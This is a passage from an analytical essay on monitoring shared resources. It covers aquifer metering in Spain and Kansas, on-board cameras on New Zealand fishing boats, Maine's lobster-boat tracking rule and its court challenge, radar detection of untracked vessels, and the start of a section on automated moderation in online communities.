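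Small farmers in Campina de Faro, on Portugal's southern coast, saw the application as a way for the authorities to control them. Residents of the area's luxury golf resorts own unregulated boreholes, and one owner said they were "too busy having fun" to attend discussions. The participants concluded that they needed an association first. Its first task would be to inventory water use, with a guarantee that nobody would use the inventory to punish people.

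The application caught on only in Requena-Utiel, in eastern Spain. Users there already had a central board, formed in 2017 after the river authority declared the aquifer in poor condition. The board developed its own version to avoid depending on the researchers or a company. Users who accounted for 65 per cent of estimated pumping reported through it in 2022, and 75 per cent in 2023. Some of the others had no meter yet, and some did not want anyone to check on them. As in the Montpellier experiment, those who stay out of a voluntary scheme may be the heaviest pumpers, though the board's representatives thought the nonparticipants in Requena-Utiel were mainly small users.

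"Governance must come first", Sanchis-Ibor and colleagues conclude. They studied three aquifers that differ in size, wealth and crops, so they cannot show that the board was the deciding factor. But farmers in all three places said they wanted to know who would hold the data, and for what purpose, before they handed it over, which fits the researchers' explanation.

### What the cases share

Where farmers cooperated with the measuring, they had usually agreed on its purpose beforehand. The table leaves out the three trials, which tested data sharing rather than enforcement.

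| Aquifer | Who set the limits | Who held the data | Who punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan 6 | Irrigators, with state approval | The state, from reports by irrigators | The state |
| Mancha Occidental | The river authority | Mainly the river authority | The river authority |
| Andhra Pradesh project | No binding limits | Farmers | Nobody |

Sheridan 6 fits poorly with a simple reading of Ostrom's principles, because the people who check the meters there answer to the state. Cox and colleagues found that communities nearly always succeeded when monitors answered to the users, but Sheridan 6 suggests that monitors don't have to if the users wrote the rules and trust the readings. Kansas had almost complete records of pumping before anybody proposed a limit, so irrigators could argue about the size of the cut without arguing about how much water was being pumped. In Mancha Occidental,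 by contrast, the authority was still trying to find out how many wells there were.

Users in both Requena-Utiel and Mancha Occidental faced a threat from above, and the law compelled both groups to form a general association. Neither factor explains why only the Requena-Utiel association made the monitoring its own.

Researchers did not choose these aquifers at random, and their reasons for choosing them are likely to distort the comparison. Sheridan 6 attracts studies because it succeeded, and several of the people who study it work for the state geological survey that supplied its data. Mancha Occidental is famous because its wetlands dried out. There are probably fewer papers about aquifers where meters made little or no noticeable difference. The irrigators of Sheridan 6 also volunteered for limits, so, like the villages that could afford forest guards, they may have been unusually able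 to cooperate before anyone could be fined.

Kansas offers the best chance of a fairer test because its meters recorded pumping for about two decades before the first plan. Researchers can follow every area that adopts limits, including those where little changes, and compare it with similar areas that do not. Irrigators would still decide where to adopt a plan, so areas where they can't agree on one would appear only in the comparison group.

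## Cameras on fishing boats

Like the irrigators of Sheridan 6, commercial fishers in New Zealand report their own use of the resource, and the state checks their figures. A meter cannot record the fish and seabirds that a crew throws back into the sea, so electronic monitoring uses cameras above the deck. The industry body Seafood New Zealand describes the country's programme, with cameras on 219 boats, as the largest in commercial fishing worldwide.

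The state owns these cameras and decides what to do about breaches, so the programme is not community enforcement. But it shows on a large scale how people's own reports change when they know somebody may check them, which matters to any association that relies on its members to say how much they took.

### How footage checks a logbook

*Overview of the rollout of on-board cameras on commercial fishing vessels* (Bolger, 2024) describes the system for the fisheries minister. Every day, the skipper files an electronic logbook that lists the catch, the fish returned to the sea and any protected animals caught by accident. Each boat also carries two to four cameras, and a screen in the wheelhouse shows the skipper what they are filming. According to the NZ Herald, the designers intended the cameras to switch to high definition when the system detected the crew setting or hauling a net, and to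 mark that footage for upload. This saves storage and reduces how much of the crew's private life is recorded.

The footage travels over the mobile phone network to a secure server, where software matches it to the logbook entry for the same haul. Reviewers ashore watch a random sample, taking more from fisheries where they expect at-risk species, and note what they see. Officials then compare the notes with the logbook. In January 2024, nine analysts did the first review and three more looked at footage the nine had referred to them, according to 1News' *Fears for NZ dolphins as commercial fishing vessels going unmonitored* (2024).

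In the first six months, the boats sent in footage of almost 6,500 fishing events, such as tows of a trawl net, and reviewers watched about 2,100 of them. In the year to June 2025, the cameras recorded more than 37,000 events, and reviewers watched about 27 per cent of the footage. Sampling keeps the cost down. Bolger forecast that the programme would cost about NZ$15.3 million a year, including NZ$2.6 million for review. If review costs rise in proportion to the footage, watching all of it would cost three or four times as much as watching 27 per cent.

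Reviewing a sample of the footage is enough to make lying risky. If reviewers watch a random 27 per cent of hauls and notice every dolphin in them, a skipper who leaves one dolphin out of the logbook has a 27 per cent chance of getting caught. Leaving out five, from five different hauls, raises the chance to 79 per cent. Since nobody on the boat knows which hauls reviewers will watch, the safest course is to report every dolphin.

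Camera monitoring depends largely on the skipper's own reports. The Office of the Ombudsman's *Ombudsman's comments on Fisheries Amendment Bill* (2026) says that ministry officials would find it hard to check thousands of hours of footage against every report, so they rely on accurate self-reporting to find incidents.

The consequences of a first discrepancy seem mild. When footage shows a mistake in the report of a protected species, officials work with the fisher to correct the data, according to Fisheries New Zealand, the branch of the ministry that runs the programme. Reviewers referred 41 of the first 2,100 events (1.9 per cent) to the compliance team, and these came from a small number of boats. Correcting the data with the fisher resembles the light first penalties in Ostrom's long-lived commons, although the correction comes from an official and the other fishers may never hear of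 it.

### What fishers reported once cameras arrived

Officials compared the logbooks that boats kept after their cameras went on with those the same boats kept from 2018 until then. The figures for February 2024 come from Bolger. Those for 1 April 2024 come from Newsroom's *Govt urged to protect seabirds on the brink of extinction* (2024) and RNZ's *Fishers more 'vigilant' with reporting after on-boat cameras introduced* (2024). The last figure comes from the Otago Daily Times' *Dolphin reports soar as cameras increase*.

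| Increase in what fishers reported | February 2024 | 1 April 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albatross interactions | 3.7 times | 3.5 times | |
| Dolphin captures | 2.5 times | 6.8 times | 6.1 times |
| Volume of fish discarded | 30% | 46% | |
| Number of fish species in the catch | 25% | 34% | |

The dolphin figure rose from 2.5 to 6.8 in under two months, which shows how unstable such multiples are when events are rare. If a group of boats used to report two dolphins in a comparable period, five reports would be 2.5 times as many, and nine more would bring the multiple to about seven. The April 2025 figure is more reliable because it covers a longer period.

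None of these numbers counts what the cameras saw. They count what fishers wrote down, which depends on both the number of captures and the share that fishers report:

reported captures = actual captures × share reported

Suppose boats now report 97 per cent of the dolphins they catch. If they catch as many as before, a sixfold increase in reports means they used to report about 16 per cent. If they catch twice as many, they used to report about 32 per cent. The reports alone are not enough to tell which is the case.

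Both sides of the fishing debate think most of the change is in the reporting. Chelsea McGaw of the conservation group Forest & Bird told the Otago Daily Times that the increase did not mean boats were catching more animals. Jeremy Helson, then the head of Seafood New Zealand, told RNZ that people were probably "much more vigilant", though he added that the seasons played some part, since the data covered only part of a year. Greenpeace concluded that there had been mass under-reporting before the cameras were introduced.

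### Separating better reports from bigger catches

Better evidence comes from an earlier trial. In October 2016, some boats that catch snapper and bluenose on long baited lines in the north-east of the country volunteered to carry cameras. Tremblay-Boyer and Abraham (2020), in *Increased fisher-reporting of seabird captures during an electronic-monitoring trial*, found that the volunteers who fished for snapper reported catching 4.4 seabirds per million hooks before the trial and 8.9 during it.

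They then used a statistical model to allow for season, year, place and each boat's habits. Cameras raised reports by an estimated 1.6 times when the model included only the volunteers, and by 2.2 times when it included the whole fleet. Boats without cameras fished in the same waters in the same years, so a season with unusually many birds is a less likely explanation here than in the national figures. But the volunteers may have been more careful than other skippers. The estimates are also based on few birds, because more than 99 per cent of fishing events had no reported capture.

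*Changes in logbook reporting by commercial fishers* (2019), by Emery and colleagues, compares Australian logbooks from before and after the government introduced cameras. Tremblay-Boyer and Abraham cite it as showing that fishers there also reported more captures of protected species afterwards. New Zealand's ministry cites both studies as evidence that fishers report well when cameras are there to check them. An increase alone does not establish that, because reported captures can double while most captures still go unreported.

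One result suggests that having a camera on board matters more than reviewing its footage. *Protected species capture interactions* (2023) compares fishers' reports with statistical estimates of how many birds the boats caught. The two agreed reasonably well when cameras were on board, even if nobody had reviewed the footage. On trips with neither an observer nor a camera, reports fell below the estimates, though the estimates seem to have been too high. If skippers respond to the chance of review, they might stop once they learn that it is close to zero, as players did under the weak quota in rural Colombia.

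Tuna boats that use surface longlines have the longest published series. All of them have had to carry cameras since January 2024. Before that, officials relied on human observers, who went on some trips. The figures below come from the Ministry for Primary Industries' *Annual Report to the Commission* (2026), which New Zealand submitted to the body that manages tuna in the western Pacific.

| Year | Seabirds reported by fishers per 1,000 hooks | Seabirds recorded by observers per 1,000 hooks they watched | Hooks covered by observers or cameras |
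|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 13% |
| 2019 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 8% |
| 2020 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 10% |
| 2021 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 12% |
| 2022 | 0.17 | 0.87 | 5% |
| 2023 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 3% |
| 2024 (cameras) | 0.20 | | 88% |
| 2025 (cameras) | 0.12 | | 92% |

Observers recorded between two and five times as many birds per hook as fishers reported, which suggests heavy under-reporting before the cameras, unless observers mostly sailed on the trips with the highest risk. The table also shows that fishers' reports more than tripled between 2020 and 2023, before this fleet had cameras. The rate in 2024 was about twice the average for 2018–2023 but only 15 per cent above the rate in 2023, so comparing it with that average attributes to the cameras some of an increase that had already begun. Electronic logbooks, compulsory on these boats since 2019, may have contributed to the earlier rise, as may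 skippers' knowledge that cameras were coming. The national albatross figure also includes trawlers and set-net boats, where the pattern may be different.

Reports fell by almost 40 per cent in 2025, and this time fewer captures are a plausible explanation. Since October 2024, longline boats have had to use devices that shield the hooks, or set their lines at night, weight them and trail streamers that scare the birds away. The ministry warns against reading much into the comparison until it has several years of data from boats with cameras. Reports can vary widely from year to year even when cameras stay in place. Turtle reports rose from 12 in 2024 to 46 in 2025, with cameras on the boats in both years, and were higher still in 2021, when there were none.

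In 2025, fishers had reported 97 per cent of the protected-species captures that reviewers found. This is the programme's strongest single result, and it checks reporting directly, whereas the multiples are only indirect evidence. The figure covers only captures that a reviewer could see. A bird that drops off the line out of view is missing from both records unless the skipper reports it. The figure also excludes the 8 per cent of longline hooks that the cameras did not monitor. The ministry says that technical or operational problems sometimes stop the systems from recording. It would be worth checking whether boats report fewer birds per hook during these gaps.

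### A 950 per cent increase in kingfish

Seafood New Zealand complains that critics quote percentages without giving the underlying numbers. It cites a 950 per cent increase that amounts to about one more fish per fishing event. Bolger's figures for discarded fish support this point.

| Fish and method | Reported discards per event with cameras | Increase | Implied earlier amount |
|---|---|---|---|
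| Spiny dogfish, trawl | 44 kg | 36% | about 32 kg |
| Kingfish, trawl | 7.7 kg | 9.5 times | about 0.8 kg |
| Snapper, trawl | 2.1 kg | 12.8 times | about 0.2 kg |
| Snapper, set net | 1.3 kg | 250 times | about 5 g |

Spiny dogfish had the smallest percentage change in the table but the largest change in weight. Reported discards rose by about 12 kilograms per tow, compared with about 7 for kingfish. The 250-fold increase for snapper in set nets is so large mostly because fishers had hardly reported these discards before.

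But a small amount per event can still matter to a fish stock. At 7.7 kilograms of kingfish per tow, 10,000 tows would come to 77 tonnes, nearly all of which would have been missing from the earlier records. Officials need such figures because they know little about many inshore stocks. They cannot say whether fishing is sustainable for 70 per cent of the 129 stocks with sparse data. Seafood New Zealand says all the new numbers are within what was expected and sustainable, which is hard to reconcile with that gap in knowledge. A fair account would give the amount per event, the total and the percentage.

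### Telling one albatross from another

An honest report that a boat caught an albatross is of limited use to conservation if it doesn't name the species, because some albatross species are far rarer than others. Fishers on longline boats reported 184 seabirds in 2025 and named the species for only about one in eight. The largest group was "smaller albatross (unidentified)".

Bell and Bell (2026), in *Identification of seabirds following review of footage from cameras*, tested how much the footage could add. Two seabird experts watched 492 clips that the ministry's reviewers had cut from the recordings. The clips showed 777 birds of 26 species.

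| | Ministry's reviewers | Seabird experts |
|---|---|---|
| Birds named to species | 42% | 97% |

When the reviewers named a species, they were right 95 per cent of the time. They mostly avoided mistakes by choosing a broad group such as "petrel, prion or shearwater". The two experts assessed the first 42 clips separately and agreed on all of them. Specialists at the Department of Conservation had already identified 227 of the birds, and the experts' answers matched theirs for 77 per cent of these, or 87 per cent if a broader label counts as a match.

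The experts reviewed almost 15 clips an hour, so their time is a small part of the cost once somebody has found the clips. Crews who held a bird up to the camera helped them, and Bell and Bell suggest encouraging this. It is another way the system works better when the people it records cooperate.

So far, software only triggers high-definition recording and matches footage to logbooks, while people interpret what the footage shows. Bolger's budget set aside NZ$5 million for artificial intelligence research and development up to mid-2025, to cut the cost of capturing, sending, processing and storing footage. A program that picked out hauls with birds in them would let reviewers cover far more than 27 per cent. Its misses would matter more than its false alarms, because reviewers can dismiss a false alarm in a minute but will never look at a haul the program missed.

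### Who may see the footage

Crews live on these boats, sometimes for months, and have reason to fear how the public would react to the recordings, because even lawful fishing can look bad on film. Craig Ellison, then acting head of the fishing company Sanford, objected to "a state surveillance system which compromises our fishing crew's privacy".

New Zealand's Official Information Act lets anyone ask the ministry for the footage. The ministry can withhold it to protect privacy, commercial interests or the future supply of information, unless the public interest in release is stronger. In practice, it usually offers a written summary, still photographs or a viewing at its office.

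In March 2026, the government proposed to exclude the footage from the Act entirely. Under the Ministry for Primary Industries' *Fisheries Amendment Bill* (2026), people could still have asked for written summaries, but officials could have shared recordings only for limited purposes such as enforcement and research. Anyone who knowingly broke the new disclosure rules would have faced a fine of up to NZ$50,000. The Ministry of Justice had advised a maximum of NZ$5,000 to NZ$10,000.

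The case for secrecy follows from how the audit works. A skipper who expects an honest report of a dead dolphin to put video of it on the news has a reason not to report the death. The Ombudsman, who reviews refusals under the Act, accepts that routine release could have this effect. But he told Parliament that the Act already protects the footage well enough. There had been only a handful of complaints, and no Ombudsman had needed to recommend releasing a full recording. He also pointed out that this exemption would be permanent, unlike the secrecy orders available to other regulators, which expire.

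His main objection is that the exemption would chiefly hide the ministry's worst failures as regulator and the industry's worst breaches. Without any right to ask for footage, the public could not find out whether a published summary matched what happened on deck. The Ombudsman can view a recording and judge whether the ministry was right to withhold it, without anyone having to broadcast it.

In June 2026, the fisheries minister told a parliamentary committee that the bill would not go further before the general election, according to WWF-New Zealand's *Backlash puts brakes on fisheries overhaul*. The Act therefore continued to cover the footage. LegaSea, which campaigned against the bill, warns in *The Bill is on Ice* that a government elected in November 2026 could revive it.

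### Costs and benefits for the fishers

Quota owners, who hold the rights to catch fish, paid a NZ$2.6 million levy for the cameras in 2023–24. Skippers who lease those rights worry that the owners will pass the cost on. Fisheries New Zealand's *Cost recovery proposals for on-board cameras* (2025) would charge the owners for equipment, review and fishery officers from October 2026. The seafood company Sealord argued that the state should pay because the reports serve the public. Some of this cost replaces spending on human observers, who needed a bunk and food on small boats. Observers also took samples from the fish, which cameras can't do.

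Some owners avoided the cameras by giving up the fishing methods that required them, which was the main reason officials cut their estimate of how many boats they would equip from about 300 to 255. For example, boats that both trapped lobsters and used set nets stopped using the nets. This may be good for dolphins, which drown in set nets, but it also shows that some people respond to a monitoring rule by changing what they do so that it no longer applies to them.

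Fishers benefit when verified reports allow looser rules. One proposal would let longline boats with cameras land marlin that are already dead when brought aboard, about 60 to 80 a year, which they now have to throw back. A pilot off the east coast of the South Island used information more as a community would. Fisheries New Zealand sent the longline fleet a daily report of where boats had caught seabirds, so that skippers could choose to move away. The pilot involved no penalties, and the scheme works only if boats report the birds they catch.

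Cameras also check compliance with a limit on the number of Hector's dolphins that fishing may kill, which officials use instead of closing large areas. Such a limit is a common-pool resource, because each death that one boat reports leaves less of the allowance for the others. Every boat therefore gains when other boats don't report deaths. Without cameras, the burden of the limit would fall on the skippers who report honestly.

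### When fishers share the quota

In New England's groundfish fishery, which catches cod, haddock and flounder, fishers run groups called sectors that share a quota. Sector members have more reason to watch each other than lone skippers do, because a member who overfishes uses up the others' share. They have much less reason to expose a member who secretly throws back dead fish.

Suppose a sector may catch 1,000 tonnes of cod and its members discard 100 tonnes. If they report the discards, they can land 900 tonnes. If they all keep quiet, they can land 1,000 tonnes, having killed 1,100. The sector gains 100 tonnes, and the damage to the stock falls on every sector. Monitors who answer only to the members would therefore be weakest at policing unreported discards, the kind of breach that cameras detect best. Making the whole sector liable for a false report would help, as would letting an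 outsider audit a sample of the footage. Either would fit Ostrom's principle that small units should sit inside larger ones.

Theft is easier for a group to police, because the victim is usually another member. In the Area A crab fishery in British Columbia, licence holders reportedly adopted electronic monitoring to stop people stealing from one another's traps. A crab fisher has a personal reason to want such records, as the farmers of La Mancha Oriental did when satellite images helped them prove their water rights. But thieves won't volunteer to carry a camera, so even a scheme most fishers want may need the state to make it compulsory. Such a scheme is closer to community enforcement if the licence holders also control the records and have a say in the penalties.

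## Vessel tracking in lobster and inshore fisheries

Lobster fishers in Maine can usually tell who has been fishing in their waters without a device, because traps are marked by buoys in their owner's colours, which anyone passing can recognise. For about a century, the fishers of each harbour have used this information to keep outsiders away, often illegally. Since December 2023, roughly a quarter of the state's lobster fishers have also had to carry a tracker that reports their boat's position to the authorities.

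### Harbour territories

The anthropologist James Acheson began documenting Maine lobster fishers' own system of territories in the 1970s. Waring and Acheson (2017), in *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine*, describe "harbor gangs" of between eight and about 50 boats, mostly from a single town. A state licence gives the legal right to set traps, but a newcomer also needs the gang's acceptance. People from local fishing families who start young with a few traps are accepted most easily. Each gang claims a territory, usually smaller than 260 square kilometres. Adult lobsters move no more than about 32 kilometres a year, so a gang that spares breeding lobsters can expect to gain some of the benefit itself.

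Fishers' sense of ownership fades with distance from most mainland harbours, but around islands, gangs tend to defend a sharp line all the way round. These unprinted boundaries run between points of land and buoys. According to National Fisherman, a fisher who crosses one, even by accident, will probably hear complaints.

Soundings' *Lobster boats set adrift in vendetta* describes how warnings to an intruder escalate. First, the intruder finds a note on a buoy or an extra hitch of line around its spindle. Next, somebody cuts a trap line and ties it back together. Then somebody hauls the traps and leaves their doors open, and finally cuts them loose. In extreme cases, somebody may set the intruder's boat adrift.

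This is close to the graduated sanctions that Ostrom found in long-lived commons. But unlike an irrigators' jury, the gang holds no hearing, so an intruder who disputes the boundary can only leave or retaliate. The heavier penalties are also crimes. Under Maine law, a court must order anyone convicted of cutting a trap line to pay restitution. Older, respected members often leave these risks to younger, "wilder" ones.

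The system can fail badly. In 2009, one lobsterman from Matinicus Island shot another in the neck in a confrontation over fishing rights, and a jury acquitted him of elevated aggravated assault. In 2016, fishers lost more than 2,500 traps to cutting along the boundary between two of Maine's lobster zones, according to Mainebiz, and investigators offered a $15,000 reward for information. Everybody could see whose traps were in the disputed water, but it was hard to find out who had cut them.

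Territories are also weaker offshore. *Capturing the Commons* reports that larger boats took lobster fishers into waters where nobody had strong claims, and some then tried to establish claims by occupying good spots for long periods. Cardoso found that a sense of territory is emerging around Mount Desert Rock, but captains tolerate boats from other harbours. The tracking rule came from the government's need for better information about these offshore waters.

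### A position every minute

The vessel tracking rule comes from the Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission (ASMFC), through which the Atlantic coastal states manage shared fish stocks. According to ASMFC (2022), the goal is to collect detailed data on where and when people fish for lobster and Jonah crab in federal waters, which begin three nautical miles from shore. Maine's version applies to the roughly 1,200 commercial lobster fishers who also hold a federal permit.

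The tracker is a small box in the wheelhouse. According to the Maine Department of Marine Resources' *Tracker Requirement and Instructions for Federal Permit Holders*, it records the time and the boat's position once a minute while the boat is moving and every six hours while it is tied up. It sends the data over the mobile phone network and stores them when the boat is out of range, so officials may not learn about a trip far offshore until the boat comes back.

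The tracker records a boat's position every minute, or about 600 times on a ten-hour trip. The satellite system that many other federal fisheries use records it hourly, or ten times on the same trip. At 6 knots, a boat travels 185 metres between one-minute reports and 11 kilometres between hourly ones. Frey, Wright and Dafoe, in *Brief in Opposition*, Maine's submission to the Supreme Court, say that the commission chose the faster rate because it distinguishes hauling traps from travelling and helps officials estimate how many traps are on each line.

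They list four uses for the data:

- estimating the size of the lobster stock
- showing federal regulators where trap lines might entangle whales
- recording which grounds lobster fishers use, before governments allocate space to other industries
- helping officers find offshore gear to inspect

The tracker must run whenever the boat is in the water, whether the owner is hauling traps, fishing for tuna or taking the family to another island. It can run on its internal battery at a mooring, and the owner may switch it off for repairs or when the boat is ashore for a long period. A fisher whose tracker breaks down may still go fishing after notifying the state. Officials added this to the rule after a lobsterman who supported tracking warned that a faulty tracker could keep boats in port.

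Vessel positions go to a database that the Atlantic states and the federal government use for fisheries statistics. State and federal officials with clearance can see them. Maine law keeps the positions confidential, and the state may not publish data that identify a boat. Fishers can look up their own tracks in the app they use to report their catch, but harbour gangs have no access to anyone's tracks.

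The state used a $4 million federal grant to buy the trackers and at least three years of mobile data. It estimated that each device would cost $150 and data $130 a year, which comes to $540 per boat over three years, or about $650,000 for 1,200 boats. Fishers may have to pay for the service once the grant runs out.

### Thompson v. Wilson

Frank Thompson, a fifth-generation lobsterman from the island of Vinalhaven, and four others sued the state in January 2024. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and officials normally need a judge's warrant to search. According to *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, by Garrison, Gilliam and colleagues, Thompson also uses his boat for family trips and to take islanders to the mainland in medical emergencies, and he once took his daughter-in-law there to give birth. The state records these journeys too. Thompson also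 considers the places where he sets his traps a trade secret, built up over generations.

Both sides made concessions that shaped the outcome. Maine accepted that tracking a boat is a search, and the lobstermen accepted that lobstering is a "closely regulated industry". The Supreme Court allows warrantless inspections in such industries if the government has a substantial interest, warrantless searches are necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the rules substitute for a warrant by giving notice and limiting officials' discretion. The trial judge dismissed the case in November 2024 but thought the constitutional questions serious enough to encourage an appeal.

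Thompson appealed alone, and the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, ruled against him on 18 November 2025. The court refused to let him withdraw the concession about regulation. Nobody disputed that Maine has a substantial interest in conserving lobsters, so the parties argued about the other two conditions.

Thompson said that the state did not need to track every minute of every trip, because it could limit tracking to federal waters or record positions less often. The judges replied that these alternatives would also be warrantless searches, and that the state had to show it needed such searches but not that it had chosen the least intrusive kind. They also accepted Maine's argument that the data would become unreliable if fishers reported their own positions or could switch the trackers on and off.

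On the remaining condition, the judges saw points for and against automation. Tracking is a constant search, whereas an inspector comes aboard only now and then. But it applies to every boat alike and records only time and position, so no officer can use it to single out one fisher or look through the cabin. Fishers may haul traps at almost any hour, so the judges saw no workable way to limit tracking to certain hours.

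This reasoning treats a machine's lack of discretion as an advantage. Ostrom valued local monitors partly because they could use discretion, as the inspectors of Yamanaka did when they ignored illegal woodcutting in a bad year. The two views are compatible if the machine only records and people decide how to respond. The ruling dealt with the recording, and the judges did not have to consider how officials might use a track against a particular fisher.

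Thompson then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. His lawyers argued that putting a device on private property is a trespass, relying on a 2012 decision about a tracker that police had attached to a suspect's car. Maine answered that he had not raised this argument in the appeals court and that his briefs there did not use the word "trespass". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 5 October 2026, as ABC News' *Supreme Court declines to hear case of a lobster fisherman* (2026) reports. The refusal leaves the First Circuit's ruling in place but does not mean that the justices agree with it. Fishers elsewhere could still challenge similar rules without conceding that their industry is closely regulated.

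### What fishers accept

Maine asked for comments on the rule in autumn 2023, and 22 people responded by email or at the public hearing. Only one clearly supported the rule. He had tried a tracker for a year and a half and did not find it a burden. He wanted the data because offshore wind developers and conservation groups had exploited the lack of information about where lobster fishers work.

Most of the others objected to the surveillance, the cost or the extra work on top of the daily catch reports they already had to file. One told the hearing, "We haven't broken any law", and said the only people he knew with trackers were those who had broken the law. Another feared that officials would use the tracks to choose sites for wind farms. A third said he could accept the tracker if it replaced the daily reports. The state replied that it would look for ways to simplify the reports.

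People who write to a regulator usually feel strongly, so these comments don't show what the average permit holder thinks. They suggest that the objections are partly about terms a regulator could change. By October 2024, the interstate commission was reconsidering some of those terms. Its lobster board asked the law enforcement committee to help define "fishing" for tracking purposes, after a working group had looked at ways to protect privacy without losing the necessary data (ASMFC, 2024). In 2026, Maine was still defending a tracking rule that applies whenever a boat is in the water.

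Fishers comply with tracking rules to keep their licences, so a high rate of working trackers would not be evidence that they accept tracking. It would be better evidence if they kept the trackers on after the rules lapsed, or if zone councils, which lobster fishers elect, asked for the data.

### Effects on harbour enforcement

No published study appears to have measured whether tracking has changed trap cutting, territorial boundaries or how gangs admit new members. Little change seems likely so far, because about three in four licence holders carry no tracker and the gangs can't see the data from those who do. The gangs also already know who is in their territory, so trackers have not replaced any task they used to do together.

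If vessel tracking has an effect, it may be on how harbour gangs punish intruders. A track that records a boat's position every minute could show that it stopped at each of 20 buoys on the night somebody cut their lines. But tracks would give the state no reason to act against the intruder, because anyone with the right licence can legally fish in another harbour's territory. If officials used tracks to identify who cut the lines, they would make the harbour's punishment riskier without replacing it. That might reduce violence, but it would also make territories harder to defend.

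It is unclear whether officials could use routine vessel tracks to prosecute someone for cutting traps. The First Circuit did not apply the Supreme Court's earlier decisions on tracking because they concerned criminal investigations. Cutting traps is a crime, so a prosecution based on the tracks might reopen the constitutional question.

The state does use trackers in individual cases. Martin (2026) reports in *Maine lobsterman forfeits excess traps after officials hide tracking devices* that officials hid devices on the boat of a man they accused of fishing 17 traps over the limit of 800. These were separate from the trackers that permit holders install themselves. Extra traps are harder for neighbours to detect than a buoy in the wrong place, because they would have to count all of one person's buoys over a wide area.

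Researchers could test whether tracking affects trap cutting by comparing reports of cut traps, before and after December 2023, in areas where many boats have federal permits and areas where few do. They would have to account for lobster and fuel prices, since a Marine Patrol sergeant told Soundings that disputes increase when fishers are short of money. Victims who plan to retaliate may also not report their losses.

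### Boats that broadcast no position

Trackers only show the positions of boats that carry them. Larger vessels often carry a transponder that broadcasts their identity and position to avoid collisions, and anyone can collect these signals, but a crew can switch the transponder off. Radar satellites can detect vessels that aren't broadcasting, even at night or through cloud. They send microwaves to the sea surface and measure the echo, which is strong from a metal hull and weak from calm water. Software then compares each bright spot in the radar image with the positions that vessels were broadcasting at that moment, and a spot without a match indicates an untracked vessel.

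Fernando Paolo, David Kroodsma and their colleagues at Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit organisation that maps fishing, used this method on images from 2017 to 2021. In 2024 they estimated that 72 to 76 per cent of the world's industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking data. Vessels can legally be missing from these data, because many countries don't require fishing boats to broadcast their positions and some keep their tracking data private. Maine's lobster boats would count as untracked in this sense even with their trackers running, because the state's data are confidential.

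The method is much less useful for small boats. The researchers' detection rate fell steeply for vessels shorter than 25 metres. The two lobster boats in Soundings' report were 10.7 and 8.5 metres long, about the size of a single pixel in these images, and wood and fibreglass reflect radar poorly. The satellites also pass over a given place only every few days, but a poacher can empty a reef in one night. A navy can use a clear detection to decide where to send a patrol, but a fishing village would still have to find out whose boat it was.

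### Guarding against outsiders

Shore radar can watch continuously and from much closer. An antenna on a 30-metre hill has a theoretical line of sight of about 28 kilometres to a boat 2 metres high, though rough seas and a small hull shorten the useful range. A drone can then fly out to photograph the boat's name or gear. Fishing cooperatives on the Pacific coast of Baja California and fishers' associations in Chile have good reason to want such equipment, because they hold exclusive rights to stretches of coast and do much of their own guarding. But there is little published evidence on whether radar, drones or trackers reduce poaching when such groups use them.

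The savings from radar depend on how many alarms the patrol boat has to answer. Suppose a cooperative spends $30,000 a year sending out a boat 300 nights at $100 a night. If a radar costs $10,000 a year to run and the boat goes out only for alarms, the total is $16,000 with 60 alarms. With 200 alarms, most of them passing yachts or false echoes, it is $30,000 again. The cooperative would still need a legal right to make intruders leave, which the divers of Puerto Peñasco lacked when outsiders fished their reserves.

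Two Maine islands gained the legal right to exclude mainland boats without using tracking devices. In 1984, the fishers of Swan's Island persuaded the state to make their informal territory a legal conservation zone, closed to mainland boats, and accepted a limit of 475 traps each. Monhegan Island got a similar zone in 1998, after a conflict with mainland fishers in which somebody sank a boat. State wardens enforce both zones, so the public pays for the response to intruders. The islanders contribute by setting fewer traps and, on Monhegan, fishing a shorter season. Waring and Acheson report that the limit on Swan's Island cut costs and raised incomes, which is better evidence about the trap limit than about how well the wardens keep outsiders away.

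The table compares these arrangements with the harbour gangs and the tracking rule.

| Arrangement | Boats under watch | Who responds to a breach | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour gang | Mainly outsiders' | Gang members, often illegally | Members, through lost traps and legal risk |
| Island conservation zone | Outsiders' and islanders' | State wardens | The state, and islanders through stricter limits |
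| Maine's tracking rule | Federal permit holders' | State and federal officers | Federal grant for at least three years |

### Watching members

Members usually welcome a device that monitors outsiders, since it protects their catch and reveals nothing about them. Monitoring members is harder. A cooperative in Punta Allen, on Mexico's Caribbean coast, had 42 members in 2014 and holds the exclusive right to catch lobster in its bay. According to *Application of the Ostrom framework in the analysis of a social-ecological system*, it adopted severe sanctions in 1988 for members who sold lobster illegally or fished on another member's grounds, and it expelled some of them. The Maine gangs lack this authority. A tracker on each boat could show who had entered another member's grounds, and the members would already have agreed on the penalty.

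Trackers would also reveal each member's best fishing spots. In Maine, fishers compete within the gang as well as against other harbours, and the successful ones have the most to lose if others can follow their tracks. Showing everyone's tracks to all members might also encourage them to take more, as in the Montpellier experiment. A cooperative could reduce both problems by keeping the tracks sealed until a member reports stolen lobster or cut traps, then having an elected committee open only those for the relevant place and night.

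## Automated moderation in self-governed online communities

Wikipedia, the online encyclopedia written by volunteers, logs every edit under the editor's account name or, for people who haven't logged in, a temporary account name. Anyone can see who changed what and undo the change, which Wikipedians call a revert. This makes it easy to find out who broke a rule, whereas a lobster cooperative could get this kind of record only from trackers. Volunteers have also automated some of the judging and punishing.

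Online communities are useful to study because there are thousands of them and they leave detailed records. In *Emergence of integrated institutions in a large population of self-governing communities*, Frey and Sumner (2018) compared 5,216 servers that unpaid amateurs ran for the video game Minecraft. A server's memory and bandwidth are a common-pool resource, since each player who logs on leaves less for the others. Administrators enforce their rules with add-on programs, including some that ban players temporarily or permanently.

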